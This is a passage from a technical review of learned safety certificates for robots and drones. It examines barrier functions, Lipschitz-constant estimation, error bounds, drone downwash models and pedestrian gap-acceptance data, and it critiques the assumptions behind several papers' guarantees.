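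The paper's barrier function also accounts for braking. It limits the closing speed to the square root of a·(d − D_s), where a is the acceleration available to the robot, d is the current distance, and D_s is the collision distance. With 4 m to spare and 1 m/s² available, the limit is 2 m/s. The proof assumes that the robot can accelerate in any direction relative to the others. According to the paper, a moving car would probably satisfy this assumption, but a car at rest would not.

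Cheng and colleagues tested the method in 1,000 randomised simulations with 3 to 12 other agents. About half of these agents headed for their goals without trying to avoid anyone, and the rest avoided collisions to varying degrees. With the box set to contain 95% of discrepancies, the robot collided in 1.5% of runs, compared with 15.0% for the same barrier function without the learned bounds. In runs without collisions, the two versions had almost the same average margin from collision (7.4 and 7.3), so the improvement did not come from making the robot more cautious overall.

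The paper's theorem states that safety holds with at least the chosen probability, here 95%. But the proof only limits the chance that a discrepancy falls outside the box at a single time step, while a run contains many steps and several agents. If 5% of discrepancies fell outside independently at each step, the chance of getting through 100 steps without one would be 0.6%. The robot did far better than that, presumably because most large discrepancies don't push a nearby agent towards it. The 1.5% is good experimental evidence for the method in this simulator, but it doesn't confirm a guarantee for whole runs.

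The researchers fitted the model to simulations of the same kind of agents they used in the test. They acknowledge that the Gaussian assumption is strong and may not hold in general, and they leave agents with several distinct options to future work. One example is a pedestrian about to pass on either the left or the right. A Gaussian prediction centres on the path straight ahead, which the pedestrian will not take, and the box can include both real options only if it is large.

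*Neural Barriers* (2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network that corrects known equations of motion. It assumes the remaining error stays below a limit with a chosen probability and requires the barrier condition to hold for the worst error within that limit. A better predictor makes the margin smaller, but the guarantee still depends on the assumed limit.

### Checking finitely many states

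The margin works only if the model's condition holds at every state in the region. The first section used a Lipschitz constant to cover the states between checked points in one dimension, and the same argument works in general. If the condition holds with slack s at every sample point, every state is within distance ρ of a sample point, and the left-hand side of the condition has Lipschitz constant L, then the condition holds throughout the region as long as L·ρ ≤ s.

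Samari and colleagues state this as a theorem about learning the certificate and checking it together. They write the conditions as a function g(x) that has to be at most zero, so the sign is the reverse of the one used here. An optimiser chooses the certificate's coefficients to make the largest value of g over all the samples as low as possible. Call the result μ*. If

μ* + L·ρ ≤ 0,

then g is at most zero at every state in the region. The slack s is simply −μ*. The engineer can test the inequality only after solving the optimisation problem, and if it fails, the usual remedy is more samples or a more flexible certificate. A version with random samples replaces ρ by a distance that holds with a chosen confidence. It keeps the small chance β that the sample was unrepresentative, but removes the violation level ε.

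The drawback is the number of samples. If every coordinate of a region runs from 0 to 1, L = 10 and the slack is 0.5, then ρ can be at most 0.05. With distance measured as the largest difference in any one coordinate, ten points per axis are enough. One pedestrian's relative position and velocity could be described in four dimensions, which would need 10⁴ points. Five pedestrians need 20 dimensions and 10²⁰ points. A computer checking a billion points per second would take more than 3,000 years.

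The theorem in the survey uses straight-line distance, which makes the count even higher because the centre of a grid cell is then further from its corners than from its sides. This difference grows with dimension. A square grid needs 20 points per axis in four dimensions (160,000 in total) and 45 per axis in 20 dimensions (about 10³³ in total).

The same argument can extend an error bound measured on a grid, like that of Zhou and colleagues, to the states between grid points. Suppose the largest error on the grid is 0.2 m/s, every state is within 0.05 of a grid point, and the error has a Lipschitz constant of 2. Then the error is at most 0.2 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.3 m/s everywhere. The error's Lipschitz constant is at most the sum of the model's constant and the true system's. An engineer can compute the model's constant but not the true system's, because that system is unknown.

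When the dynamics are unknown, every sample also requires an experiment: starting the system in the chosen state and recording what it does next. Samari and colleagues consider this practical mainly in simulators. Nobody can place a stranger exactly 1.05 m from a robot, walking at 1.4 m/s, and then repeat this for thousands of other combinations of distance and speed.

Knowledge of the system's structure can replace most of these samples. If the dynamics are linear and the measurements are free of noise, a single sufficiently varied recording determines how the system responds to the controller. The recording needs at least as many steps as there are state variables and commands combined, so 25 steps could suffice for 20 state variables and 5 commands. This result does not cover a pedestrian who keeps walking until the robot is 2 m away and then steps aside, because that response is not linear.

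### Certificates for networks without a joint grid

Another way to reduce the number of samples is to cover each agent's states separately. Zaker, Nejati and Lavaei (2025), in *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies*, do this for networks of any size, even when nobody knows the equations of the parts or which parts affect which. (They treat the number of parts as infinite because vehicles, for example, can keep joining a road network.)

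Each part i has its own function B_i, which is low in its starting states and high in its dangerous ones. Its inputs are the part's own state x_i, while the influence of the neighbours enters as a separate quantity d_i. From one step to the next, B_i has to satisfy

B_i(next state) − λ_i·B_i(x_i) ≤ S_i(d_i, x_i) + c_i,

with λ_i between 0 and 1 and c_i a positive constant. The term S_i, known as the supply rate, describes how much the neighbours can contribute to a rise in B_i. A weighted sum of all the B_i then serves as the barrier certificate for the network.

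Earlier methods used the known connections to show that the supply rates cancel out across the network. Zaker and colleagues avoid the need to know the connections by finding an upper limit β_i for each supply rate from the samples. Their main condition is that the weighted sum of

η_i + β_i + L_i·θ_i

over all parts is at most zero. Here η_i is the largest violation found at the samples (negative if there is slack), L_i is a Lipschitz constant and θ_i is the covering distance. This is the covering argument applied to one part at a time. The grid has to cover only that part's states and the influences on it. With ten points per axis, five agents with four state variables and four influence variables each would need 5 × 10⁸ samples in total instead of 10²⁰. The saving shrinks if an agent has many neighbours and needs separate influence variables for each.

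Instead of the joint grid, the method relies on several assumptions about the parts. The states and influences must stay within known, bounded sets, and the influences must be measurable during data collection. The dynamics must have Lipschitz constants that hold for all parts. The paper estimates these constants from samples, and its "correctness guarantee" depends on the assumption, stated in a footnote, that the estimates are accurate.

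The paper also defines danger too narrowly, counting the network as unsafe only when every part is in its own unsafe set. Since the theorem lets slack in some parts compensate for violations in others, it could certify a network in which one part becomes dangerous while the rest remain safe. That does not happen in the two worked examples, where all parts are identical and each satisfies the conditions by itself. In one example, every room in a building has to stay below 12 degrees. The researchers used 12,000 samples for a room, and the computation took less than a tenth of a second. Each room then stays below the limit whatever its neighbours do within the assumed range. This needs no contract among the agents, but the range has to include a neighbour's worst possible behaviour.

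### How errors grow over time

A barrier filter measures the state at every step, so earlier prediction errors do not affect the current condition. Other proofs rely on predictions many steps ahead, for example to show that a vehicle can finish overtaking before it meets oncoming traffic. In these proofs, each step after the first starts from a predicted state that already contains some error.

Suppose the model's error in a single step is at most e, and the true dynamics have Lipschitz constant L from one step to the next. Two nearby states can then move apart by a factor of up to L per step. If Δ_t is the distance between predicted and true states after t steps,

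Δ_{t+1} ≤ L·Δ_t + e.

Starting from an exact measurement, the errors after T steps add up to at most e + L·e + L²·e and so on up to L^(T−1)·e, which is

e·(L^T − 1)/(L − 1).

When L equals 1, every term is e and the sum is T·e. With an error of 1 mm per step and 50 steps, the bound is about 1 cm for L = 0.9, 5 cm for L = 1 and 1.16 m for L = 1.1. The total levels off when L is below 1 because old errors fade, but when L is above 1 they grow exponentially and the earliest error contributes most.

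*Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses this sum to certify manoeuvres that a learned controller proposes. The method simulates the manoeuvre without disturbances and draws a ball around each predicted state, whose radius is the sum plus an allowance for uncertainty in the starting position. If the ball at some step lies entirely in the target region, and all balls up to that step contain only safe states, the manoeuvre succeeds for any disturbance within the assumed limit. The disturbance can represent model error or the uncertain actions of other agents.

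In one test, a Crazyflie drone had to overtake another in a race to a gate. The prediction covered 15 steps, and the other drone's acceleration was uncertain by up to 0.1 m/s². The second test, in simulation, covered 30 steps of overtaking on a highway with an oncoming vehicle. A vehicle could compute either certificate about ten times per second.

The balls are often larger than they need to be. For a point mass with steps of 0.1 s and a state written as position in metres and velocity in metres per second, the Lipschitz constant is about 1.05, so the formula allows an initial error to grow twelvefold over 50 steps. The error can grow only about fivefold, because a velocity error makes the position error grow linearly rather than exponentially. Li and colleagues therefore offer a second method that follows the possible states more closely but needs more computation. In simulation, every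 manoeuvre that started in the set certified by this method succeeded. With real drones, they report success from all 50 tested starting states, after excluding a few crashes that they attribute to low batteries and to sunlight that disrupted the motion-tracking cameras. The exclusion is reasonable for testing the theorem, which assumes a working drone with accurate position data, but those crashes still matter for the safety of anyone standing near the gate.

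Errors can also grow from one agent to the next. Zaker and colleagues describe a chain in which each part settles at twice the value of the one before it. Every part is stable by itself, but the tenth settles at 512 times the value of the first. Longer chains reach higher values, so no single limit holds for every length.

### If the true constant is twice the assumed one

If the error bound is wrong by some factor, the margin is wrong by the same factor. Suppose the engineer in the corridor example adds a margin for errors of 0.3 m/s, but the true errors reach 0.6 m/s. The margin covers only half of the error, and with α = 1 per second the other half allows an intrusion of up to 0.3 m. Underestimating L_h by a factor of two has the same effect, but this mistake is easier to avoid because the engineer chose h.

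The earlier example of the covering argument used L = 10, a slack of 0.5 and a covering distance of 0.05. If L is really 20, the left-hand side can drop by 1 between samples, so the condition may fail by up to 0.5. It might still hold everywhere, but this is no longer proved. If only the rate condition fails, and by no more than 0.5 both in the safe set and in the strip outside it, the bound on the intrusion still applies and h stays above −0.5/α. To restore the original guarantee, the engineer has to halve the covering distance, which takes 16 times as many samples in four dimensions and about a million times as many in 20.

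In Zaker and colleagues' building example, the Lipschitz constants could be more than 13 times as large as estimated and the certificate would still hold. In their vehicle example, they could be more than eight times as large. Reporting this ratio helps readers judge how much the result depends on the estimate.

There is far less room for error in L when predicting over many steps. Doubling the error per step only doubles the bound on the final error, but if L is 2 instead of 1, an error of 1 mm per step can grow to more than a metre after ten steps. After 50 steps, the bound is about a billion kilometres. Even a much smaller mistake in L matters. Changing L from 1.1 to 1.2, which doubles only its excess over 1, raises the bound after 50 steps from 1.16 m to about 45 m, far more than the width of a typical corridor.

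## Estimating the error bound and the Lipschitz constant from data

The margins in the previous section depend on an error bound and several Lipschitz constants, which engineers usually estimate from data when they have no equations for the true system. Data can show that an estimated Lipschitz constant is too small, but not that it is large enough.

### Refuting a constant and confirming one

Suppose an engineer assumes that a pedestrian's speed changes by at most 0.5 m/s per metre of gap. Two exact measurements, 1.2 m/s at a gap of 3 m and 0.9 m/s at 2.8 m, show a change of 1.5 m/s per metre, so the assumption is false. No finite set of measurements could prove such an assumption true, because the speed could rise and fall steeply between any two measured gaps.

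A sample can miss a small region where behaviour changes sharply. For example, pedestrians might walk at a steady 1.2 m/s except when the robot is moving at over 2 m/s and the gap shrinks from 2.1 m to 2 m. Within that band they hesitate, slowing to 0.2 m/s and then returning to 1.2 m/s. The slope of their speed against the gap has magnitude 20 m/s per metre inside the band and is zero elsewhere. If the recorded gaps range evenly from 1 to 11 m and the robot moves that fast in a tenth of the recordings, a recorded point has a 0.1% chance of falling in the band.

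An independent sample misses the band with probability 0.999, so 1,000 samples all miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the steepest slope in the data is then zero. About 3,000 samples would reduce the risk to 5%, but they could still all miss a narrower band. With only one sample in the band, the drop is visible but its slope is underestimated, because any line from that sample to a point outside the band crosses flat ground. Measuring the slope properly takes at least two samples in the band, and 1,000 samples include fewer than two about 74% of the time. Estimates from real recordings are worse, because 1,000 video frames of one person walking are equivalent to far fewer than 1,000 independent samples.

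Measurement noise makes even refuting a proposed Lipschitz constant less certain. If each speed reading can be off by 0.05 m/s, two readings taken at gaps that differ by 1 cm can show a slope of 10 m/s per metre when the true slope is zero.

### How many samples an estimate needs

Every estimate therefore relies on an assumption about how the function behaves between the samples. *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) proves how many samples any method needs under mild assumptions of this kind. The main assumption is that no second derivative of the function exceeds a number K, which limits how fast the slope can change. Huang's doctoral thesis, *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning* (2023), also gives the details.

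Take a box with d dimensions and sides of length M, and suppose the measurements are free of noise. To estimate the Lipschitz constant to within ε for every function that satisfies the assumption, a method needs at least

n ≥ (M·K / (20·ε))^d

samples, with distance measured in a straight line. If M·K is 20 and ε is 0.1, that is 10,000 samples in four dimensions and 10²⁰ in 20, the same numbers as for the simplest grid in the previous section. Choosing each sample in the light of earlier ones does not get around the bound. It describes the hardest function in the class, and a particular system may need far fewer samples, but the samples alone can't tell the engineer whether it does.

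With noise-free measurements in four dimensions, halving ε multiplies this minimum by 16. For Gaussian noise and randomly placed samples, Huang proves a bound for the closely related task of finding the steepest point. In that bound, halving ε multiplies the number of samples by more than 256.

Huang and his co-authors also propose an estimator that reaches these rates. It divides the region into small cells, fits a plane to the samples in each cell by least squares, and returns the slope of the steepest plane. As the cells shrink and the number of samples in each grows fast enough, the estimate converges to the true constant. The proof requires a bounded, convex region, a limit on the second derivatives, samples that are well spread within each cell, and uncorrelated noise with zero mean and finite variance.

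Convergence does not bound the estimate's error after a finite number of samples. The version with a finite-sample guarantee takes as inputs the noise variance and K, a limit on how fast the slope changes, so the engineer needs one unknown limit to estimate another. In the hesitation example, the slope has to go from zero to 20 m/s per metre within 5 cm, so K is at least 400. An engineer who assumes that K is 2 has therefore ruled out the hesitation before collecting any data. The estimate can also be too low, which is unsafe. In one dimension and without noise, the slope of a fitted line is a weighted average of the slopes in its cell, so it can never exceed the true constant.

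According to Huang, control methods that need a Lipschitz constant often don't account for the error in estimating it, which is a problem when their guarantees are meant to hold in the worst case. The certificates of Zaker and colleagues are one example.

Keslin's 2026 note, *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, explains that no upper bound on the Lipschitz constant can be estimated unless every input has been sampled, because the constant is a maximum over all inputs. Despite the note's title, the data support only a lower confidence bound. For each candidate constant, the method tests whether any function with that constant or a smaller one fits the noisy averages closely enough. The smallest candidate that passes is the bound. As the number of sampled inputs grows, the method rejects every candidate below the true constant with probability approaching 1.

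Keslin suggests that a looser confidence level raises the bound, so it overestimates the true constant more often. But at any level, the bound cannot exceed the steepest slope between two sample averages, because some function with that maximum slope passes through all of them exactly. The bound therefore doesn't account for the hesitation if the sample doesn't include it.

### An error bound near the data

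Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, turn an estimated constant into a complete safety guarantee for a robot. Let f be the true system, which maps a state and a command to the next state, and let g be the learned model. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of the error f − g, which is known at every training point. By the covering argument, the error at a new point is at most the error at the nearest training point plus L times the distance between them. Over a whole region, the error bound is

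e = e₀ + L·b,

where e₀ is the largest error on the training points in the region and b is the greatest distance from any point of the region to the nearest training point. In the paper's one-dimensional illustration, L is 0.19, b is 0.36 and e₀ is 0.116, so the bound is 0.186. If L were really twice as large, the bound would have to be 0.256.

Knuth and colleagues estimate the constant L using extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima. They draw a batch of random pairs of points, compute the slope of the error between the two points in each pair, and keep the largest slope. They repeat this for many batches. As the batches grow, the distribution of the maxima approaches one of three types, and only one, the reverse Weibull distribution, has a finite upper end. If the maxima follow that type, its upper end is the Lipschitz constant. They fit this distribution to the maxima, estimate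 its upper end, and add an allowance for uncertainty in the fit so that the result exceeds the true constant with a chosen probability p.

The paper states that p is valid only in the limit of infinitely large batches. A goodness-of-fit test checks whether the maxima are consistent with a reverse Weibull distribution, and they passed comfortably in every reported experiment. Passing shows only that the sampled slopes do not contradict the fit. If every sampled pair misses a steep band, the fit and the test result are the same as if the band did not exist.

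The method then constructs the trusted domain, the region in which the planner may rely on the model. This domain consists of balls of radius r around every training point except those where the model's error is unusually large. The method enlarges r until r exceeds e, and reports failure if L reaches 1. The planner then stays within r − e of one of these points. Since the true next state is at most e away from the predicted one, the robot cannot leave the trusted domain in a single step.

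To keep errors from accumulating, the controller computes a command at each step that the model predicts will return the robot to the plan by the end of that step. The robot then ends every step within e of the plan. This requires at least as many independent commands as state variables. A robot arm with velocity control has enough, but a robot facing a pedestrian does not, because none of its commands sets the pedestrian's position.

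Besides L, the guarantee requires the Lipschitz constants of two parts of the learned model: how the state evolves without a command, and how commands alter it. If the three estimates use independent samples and each is high enough with probability p, all three are high enough with probability p³. The experiments use p = 0.975, which gives 92.7%. Without independence, the probability would still be at least 92.5%. If all three estimates are high enough, the guarantee holds for all time and not just for one run.

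All the experiments took place in simulation. Knuth and colleagues compared their planner with a version that used a learned model but skipped the checks. The errors below are the largest deviations from the plan in any run, in the mixed units of each system's state.

| System | Samples for estimating L | Error bound e | Largest deviation | Largest deviation without the checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
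| Two-dimensional test system, 70 runs | 1,000 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.2 |
| Quadrotor, 100 runs | 1,000,000 | 0.134 | about 0.01 | 153 |
| Seven-joint arm, 25 runs | 275 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.27 |

No run exceeded its bound. The quadrotor never collided in a further 500 runs with obstacles, and the arm never collided in 20 runs around a table. The arm's largest deviation in those 20 runs was 0.107, against a bound of 0.111.

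This is good evidence for planning close to the data, since the version without the checks often entered regions where its model was useless. It is weaker evidence that the estimated constants were right. The quadrotor's bound was more than ten times its largest deviation, so L could have been far too low with every run still staying within the bound. For the arm, the 275 samples had to represent a 14-dimensional space of joint angles and commands. The theory also requires independent samples, but the arm's data came from an expert's recorded trajectories and small variations around them, so the samples probably weren't independent.

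The method assumes a deterministic system. Otherwise, two samples can have identical inputs but different outputs, which makes the slope between them infinite. Recordings of pedestrians contain many such pairs unless the inputs include whatever made the people behave differently.

### Gaussian-process bounds

The error bound can also come from a statistical model's uncertainty, rather than from a distance multiplied by a constant. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) assume that their model is well calibrated, meaning that, with a chosen probability, the prediction error is at most β times the model's stated uncertainty at every state and for every command. They mostly use a Gaussian process, as Cheng and colleagues do for their margins. A Gaussian process allows for noisy measurements, and its uncertainty is small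 near the data and grows farther away.

Calibration replaces the Lipschitz constant in only one of its two uses. Berkenkamp and colleagues still assume, separately, that the true dynamics have a known Lipschitz constant, which they need to extend a check from grid points to all states.

Calibration also requires a number that the data do not provide. For Gaussian processes, the paper gives

β = B + 4ν·√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

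where ν is the noise level, γ measures how much the data could reveal about the function, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. B is an upper limit on the size of the unknown part of the dynamics, in a norm that penalises irregular functions. The engineer has to choose B, and a value that is too low makes the bands too narrow, just as a low Lipschitz constant makes the error bound too small. Surprising data do not correct the mistake automatically. As long as the settings of the Gaussian process stay fixed, the width of its bands depends on where the samples lie and not on the measured values.

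The paper's certificate is a Lyapunov function, whose value must fall at every step so that the system stays in a region and approaches a target. In the experiment, a neural network learned to balance a simulated pendulum, starting from a model with too low a mass and no friction. It gathered data only inside the certified region, which grew as data came in but stayed within the truly safe region, and the pendulum never fell.

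For this test, Berkenkamp and colleagues set β to 2 because the theoretical value was too conservative. They note that the bound then holds with high probability for each state separately, not for all states together, so the theorem does not cover the version they ran. Calibration is easier to test than a Lipschitz constant, since an engineer can count how often new measurements fall inside the bands. But the count is an average over the situations in the data, so a failure confined to 0.1% of them would barely change it.

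### The network's constant and the world's

Engineers can compute an upper limit on a neural network's Lipschitz constant from its weights. If three layers stretch distances by factors of at most 2, 1.5 and 3, and the functions between them don't stretch distances, the whole network stretches them by at most the product of those factors, 9. The true constant may be much lower, because the directions one layer stretches most may not be the ones the next layer stretches most. Huang notes that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for simple networks. Optimisation methods can give tighter limits than the product, but Knuth and colleagues found that one such method did not scale to their networks, so they estimated those constants by sampling too.

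Engineers can also limit the Lipschitz constant during training. Spectral normalisation, for example, rescales each layer's weights so that the layer cannot stretch distances by more than a set factor.

Neither technique works on pedestrians, and a smooth network can make the problem worse. In the hesitation example, the true speed changes by 1 m/s over 5 cm. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can change its prediction by only 0.05 m/s over that distance, so its error must be at least 0.475 m/s at one end or the other.

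A paper from February 2026 confuses the two constants in the middle of a safety proof. Chandra, Navneet and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning*, train a controller for traffic lights using a learned model of the traffic and a Lyapunov function. Their theorem states that average violations of limits on queues, waiting times and throughput eventually become small if the model's error stays below a threshold. The threshold is inversely proportional to

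L_V·(1 + J),

where L_V is a Lipschitz constant of the Lyapunov function. That function is a network plus a simple quadratic term, so the engineer can bound L_V. J should be a bound on the Jacobian of the true traffic dynamics, the matrix of partial derivatives that describes how strongly the next state responds to the current one.

In the full proof, J starts out as a property of the true dynamics. Chandra and colleagues then replace it with the learned model's Jacobian as a proxy, because the true dynamics are not available. The theorem is supposed to establish how close the model must be to reality, yet this step already assumes that the model responds to changes as reality does. That is circular. (The paper has a passage on circularity, but it concerns a different issue, that the threshold depends on the policy it helps to train.)

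Substituting the model's J for that of the real traffic can change whether the condition holds. The model's reported J of 1.23 gives a threshold of 0.089, so the measured error of 0.074 passes. If the real traffic's J were above about 1.68, the threshold would fall below 0.074 and the condition would fail.

This step could be repaired by using road capacity instead of J to limit the size of the next traffic state, since the proof uses J only for that purpose. Two other gaps would remain. The proof treats the measured error as a bound at each state, but it is an average over held-out data. The last line of the derivation also divides the threshold by the typical size of the state, a factor that the theorem leaves out.

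In simulations with 16 junctions, 95.2% of episodes had no violation with the Lyapunov constraint, compared with 71.4% when Chandra and colleagues removed it. The constraint evidently helps in these simulations, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to help on real roads.

### Constants from physical limits

Defenders of these methods can reply that engineers do not have to learn everything from data. Pedestrians and cars each have a maximum speed and acceleration. These limits are physical, so they apply even in situations that nobody has recorded.

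The reply works well over short times. Suppose a pedestrian cannot accelerate or brake at more than 3 m/s². If the robot has just measured a speed of 1.2 m/s, the speed a tenth of a second later is between 0.9 and 1.5 m/s. A prediction that the pedestrian will keep walking at the same speed therefore has an error bound of 0.3 m/s, and deriving it takes no training data. The corridor example assumes this bound, which is sufficient for a barrier filter that measures the pedestrian ten times a second.

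Physical limits also rule out the hesitation described earlier. With the robot moving at over 2 m/s towards a pedestrian who keeps walking forward, the gap shrinks by 5 cm in less than 0.025 seconds. The pedestrian's speed can change by at most 0.075 m/s in that time, far less than the 1 m/s in the example. At a closing speed of 2 m/s, physics alone therefore gives a Lipschitz constant of 1.5 m/s per metre of gap. The constant grows as the closing speed falls, however, and is too large to be useful when the two are hardly approaching each other.

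These constants describe how a single encounter unfolds, but they do not guarantee that two encounters that begin almost identically will stay similar. One pedestrian may brake when the robot approaches at 1.01 m/s, while another keeps walking when it approaches at 0.99 m/s, and both obey the acceleration limit. If one pedestrian brakes and the other accelerates, both as hard as possible, their speeds can differ by up to 0.6 m/s after a tenth of a second. The acceleration limit caps this difference, but it does not limit how small a change in the robot's behaviour can cause it.

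Over longer times, the limits become too loose to be practical. After one second, the pedestrian's position is uncertain by up to 1.5 m. A robot could avoid prediction by assuming that every pedestrian may come towards it at top speed. With a top speed of 3 m/s and α = 1 per second, it would have to stop advancing at a gap of 4 m, which would make it useless in most corridors.

Physical limits thus bound the robot's own motion, the motion of others between measurements, and how far anyone can travel in a given time. They do not determine which way a pedestrian will step, whether a driver will yield, or how either will respond to the robot's next action. Engineers add a learned model to predict these choices, so a certificate that relies on the model's predictions needs an error bound that physical limits cannot provide.

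## Whether physical and human interactions are smooth enough

Engineers can extend an error bound from recorded situations to new ones only if the true behaviour changes without sudden jumps in between. The airflow between drones changes steeply but without jumps. Collisions between hard objects change their motion abruptly, and people waiting for a gap in traffic switch suddenly from standing still to stepping out.

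### Contact

When two hard objects collide, their velocities change almost instantly. Suppose a robot rolls towards a wall at 2 m/s and rebounds at 1 m/s. If two such robots start a micrometre apart, one may hit the wall just before the next measurement and the other just after, so their measured velocities differ by 3 m/s. If the impact takes no time, no Lipschitz constant is large enough, because the velocities can differ by 3 m/s however close together the robots start.

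Real surfaces compress slightly on contact, so a Lipschitz constant exists, but it is very large. If a wall pushes back with 100,000 newtons per metre of compression, the deceleration of a 1 kg robot changes by 100,000 m/s² per metre. To check a condition on that deceleration with a slack of 0.5 m/s², the covering argument needs a sample point within 5 micrometres of every state.

A certificate against collisions can leave out contact, because the robot touches nobody while it is in the safe set. Walking robots and arms that pick things up can't avoid contact, so their proofs have to handle each impact separately. A system that jumps can still be safe. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) defines safety through the viability kernel, the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure for all time, and notes that in discrete time this definition also works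 for discontinuous dynamics. But when there is a jump, the engineer can't infer what happens between the checked states.

### Downwash between drones

A drone's rotors push air down onto any drone below it. The resulting force, called downwash, is hard to calculate from physics, so earlier work kept Crazyflie drones, which measure only 9 cm from rotor to rotor, at least 60 cm apart vertically. *Neural-Swarm* (Shi, Hönig and colleagues, 2020) points out that a Crazyflie hovering 30 cm above another pushes it down with only 9 g of force, which the lower drone's motors can offset.

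They trained a neural network to predict the vertical force from the relative positions and velocities of the neighbours. It handles any number of neighbours much as the networks of Qin and colleagues do, but sums the neighbours' features instead of keeping the largest. During training, spectral normalisation kept the Lipschitz constants of its component networks below a chosen limit. In flight, the controller adjusts the thrust to cancel the predicted force.

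The training data came from one minute of flight per scenario, with two to four drones. In the test, drones at different heights swapped sides and passed directly over one another, 20 to 25 cm apart. Each controller flew the task six times. The table gives the largest height error of any drone, in centimetres.

| Controller | 2 drones | 3 drones | 4 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned model | 9.4 | 13.9 | 20.9 | 31.4 |
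| Trained with 2 drones | 2.7 | 15.0 | 29.4 | not reported |
| Trained with 3 drones | 2.6 | 8.2 | 14.0 | 15.9 |
| Trained with 4 drones | 2.4 | 6.1 | 10.2 | 15.0 |

The networks trained with three or four drones reduced the error at every fleet size. The network trained with two drones did worse than no model once a third drone joined. Forces from several drones do not simply add up, and flights with two drones contain no examples of the combined effect. Spectral normalisation kept the two-drone network smooth too, but its predictions for larger fleets were still wrong.

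Shi and colleagues also prove that each drone's position error shrinks until it is no larger than

d_m / (λ²·k),

where λ and k describe how strongly the controller corrects errors and d_m is the fastest rate at which the network's prediction error can change over time. They assume that d_m exists. Spectral normalisation does not guarantee this, because it limits only the prediction and not the real force. The proof also takes for granted that the motors deliver the commanded thrust. With three or more drones the motors occasionally reached their limit, and the paper gives this as the reason for the larger errors in those flights.

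*Neural-Swarm2* (Shi, Hönig and colleagues, 2020) addresses the thrust limit with a planner that keeps the predicted force on each drone below what it can withstand. In flights with 16 drones of two sizes, as little as 24 cm apart vertically, the worst errors were up to three times smaller than without the learned model. *Nonlinear MPC for Quadrotors in Close-Proximity Flight with Neural Network Downwash Prediction* (2023) also uses spectral normalisation in its downwash model.

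Downwash is close to the best case for these methods because the force varies over centimetres instead of micrometres, and engineers can repeat a flight as often as they like. In flight tests, a smooth network could predict the force well in formations like those in its training data.

### A pedestrian with a private threshold

Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb crosses only if the next car is more than 3 seconds away. She waits if the gap is 2.999 s and sets off at 1.3 m/s if it is 3.001 s. One second later, her position in the two cases differs by 1.3 m, although the gaps differed by only 0.002 s. That is a slope of 650 metres per second of gap. The slope grows without bound as the two gaps approach 3 s from either side, so her behaviour has no Lipschitz constant.

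But thresholds differ from person to person. The probability that a random pedestrian accepts a gap is the share of people whose threshold lies below it. If the thresholds are spread out, this share rises gradually as the gap grows.

*Wait or cross?* (Ye, Che and colleagues, 2026) reports data close to a distribution of thresholds. In the study, 603 people watched a virtual-reality video of nine automated trucks passing at 20 km/h, with gaps that grew from 2 to 9 s, and pressed a button to cross. The average accepted gap was 5.35 s. 0.82% of participants accepted the 2 s gap and 10.11% accepted a gap of 3 s or less, so the share who had crossed rose by about 9 percentage points between 2 and 3 s.

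The nine trucks left only eight gaps, too few to establish that this apparent smoothness is real. The results would be the same if everyone in those 9 percentage points had a threshold of exactly 2.5 s. That is unlikely among several dozen strangers, but the data don't rule it out. The gaps also always came in increasing order, so the effect of a larger gap can't be separated from that of a longer wait. Finally, participants pressed a button instead of walking in front of a truck, and they may behave differently on a real road.

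Perceptual errors smooth the behaviour of a single person too. In *Modeling human road crossing decisions as reward maximization with visual perception limitations* (2023), a simulated pedestrian with perfect information accepted every gap in traffic, whether 2.3, 4.6 or 6.9 s. When the model included the limits of human vision, the acceptance rate rose with the gap, as it does in real people. In *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024), Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues developed a model of this kind that can be fitted to individuals, and tested it on the crossing decisions of 20 people in virtual reality.

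For example, suppose the pedestrian with the 3 s threshold misjudges gaps by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 s. Her probability of crossing then increases with the gap at a rate of at most 0.8 per second. Halving the standard deviation doubles this maximum rate.

Smooth curves also describe averages well. *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* (2023) compares the observed rates at which pedestrians accepted gaps, at several vehicle speeds and gap sizes, with a smooth model based on how a vehicle appears to grow as it approaches. The model's typical error was 5 percentage points.

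How sharply drivers' acceptance of a gap rises with its length may depend on whether they think the other car is automated. Unni, Trende and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions*, asked 13 drivers in a simulator to turn left through oncoming traffic. They told the drivers that the yellow cars were automated and avoided risks, although all the cars behaved alike. Drivers accepted gaps of about 3.1 s half the time in front of either kind of car. Acceptance rose from 5% to 95% over a 4.17 s range of gap lengths for human-driven cars, but over only 0.65 s for the supposedly automated ones. On the study's fitted logistic curve, those ranges correspond to maximum slopes of about 0.35 and 2.3 per second.

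If the difference is real, the label alone made the Lipschitz constant more than six times as large. The exact ratio is unreliable, because there were only 13 drivers, all young, and automated cars made up only 15% of the traffic. But a constant measured from how people respond to human drivers may not hold for how they respond to an automated car.

### Comparing people or comparing probabilities

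Some proofs still hold for a pedestrian who decides by a fixed threshold and others don't, depending on what the proof compares. The multi-step error formula from the section on margins assumes that the true system takes nearby states to nearby states. This is false for a pedestrian with a threshold of 3 s, because gaps of 2.999 s and 3.001 s lead to states that are far apart. A more accurate sensor makes the problem rarer but doesn't remove it.

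Other proofs need only the probability of each outcome. Let B be a danger score between 0 and 1 for each state, and let p be the probability that the pedestrian crosses. The expected score after her decision is

p·B(cross) + (1 − p)·B(wait).

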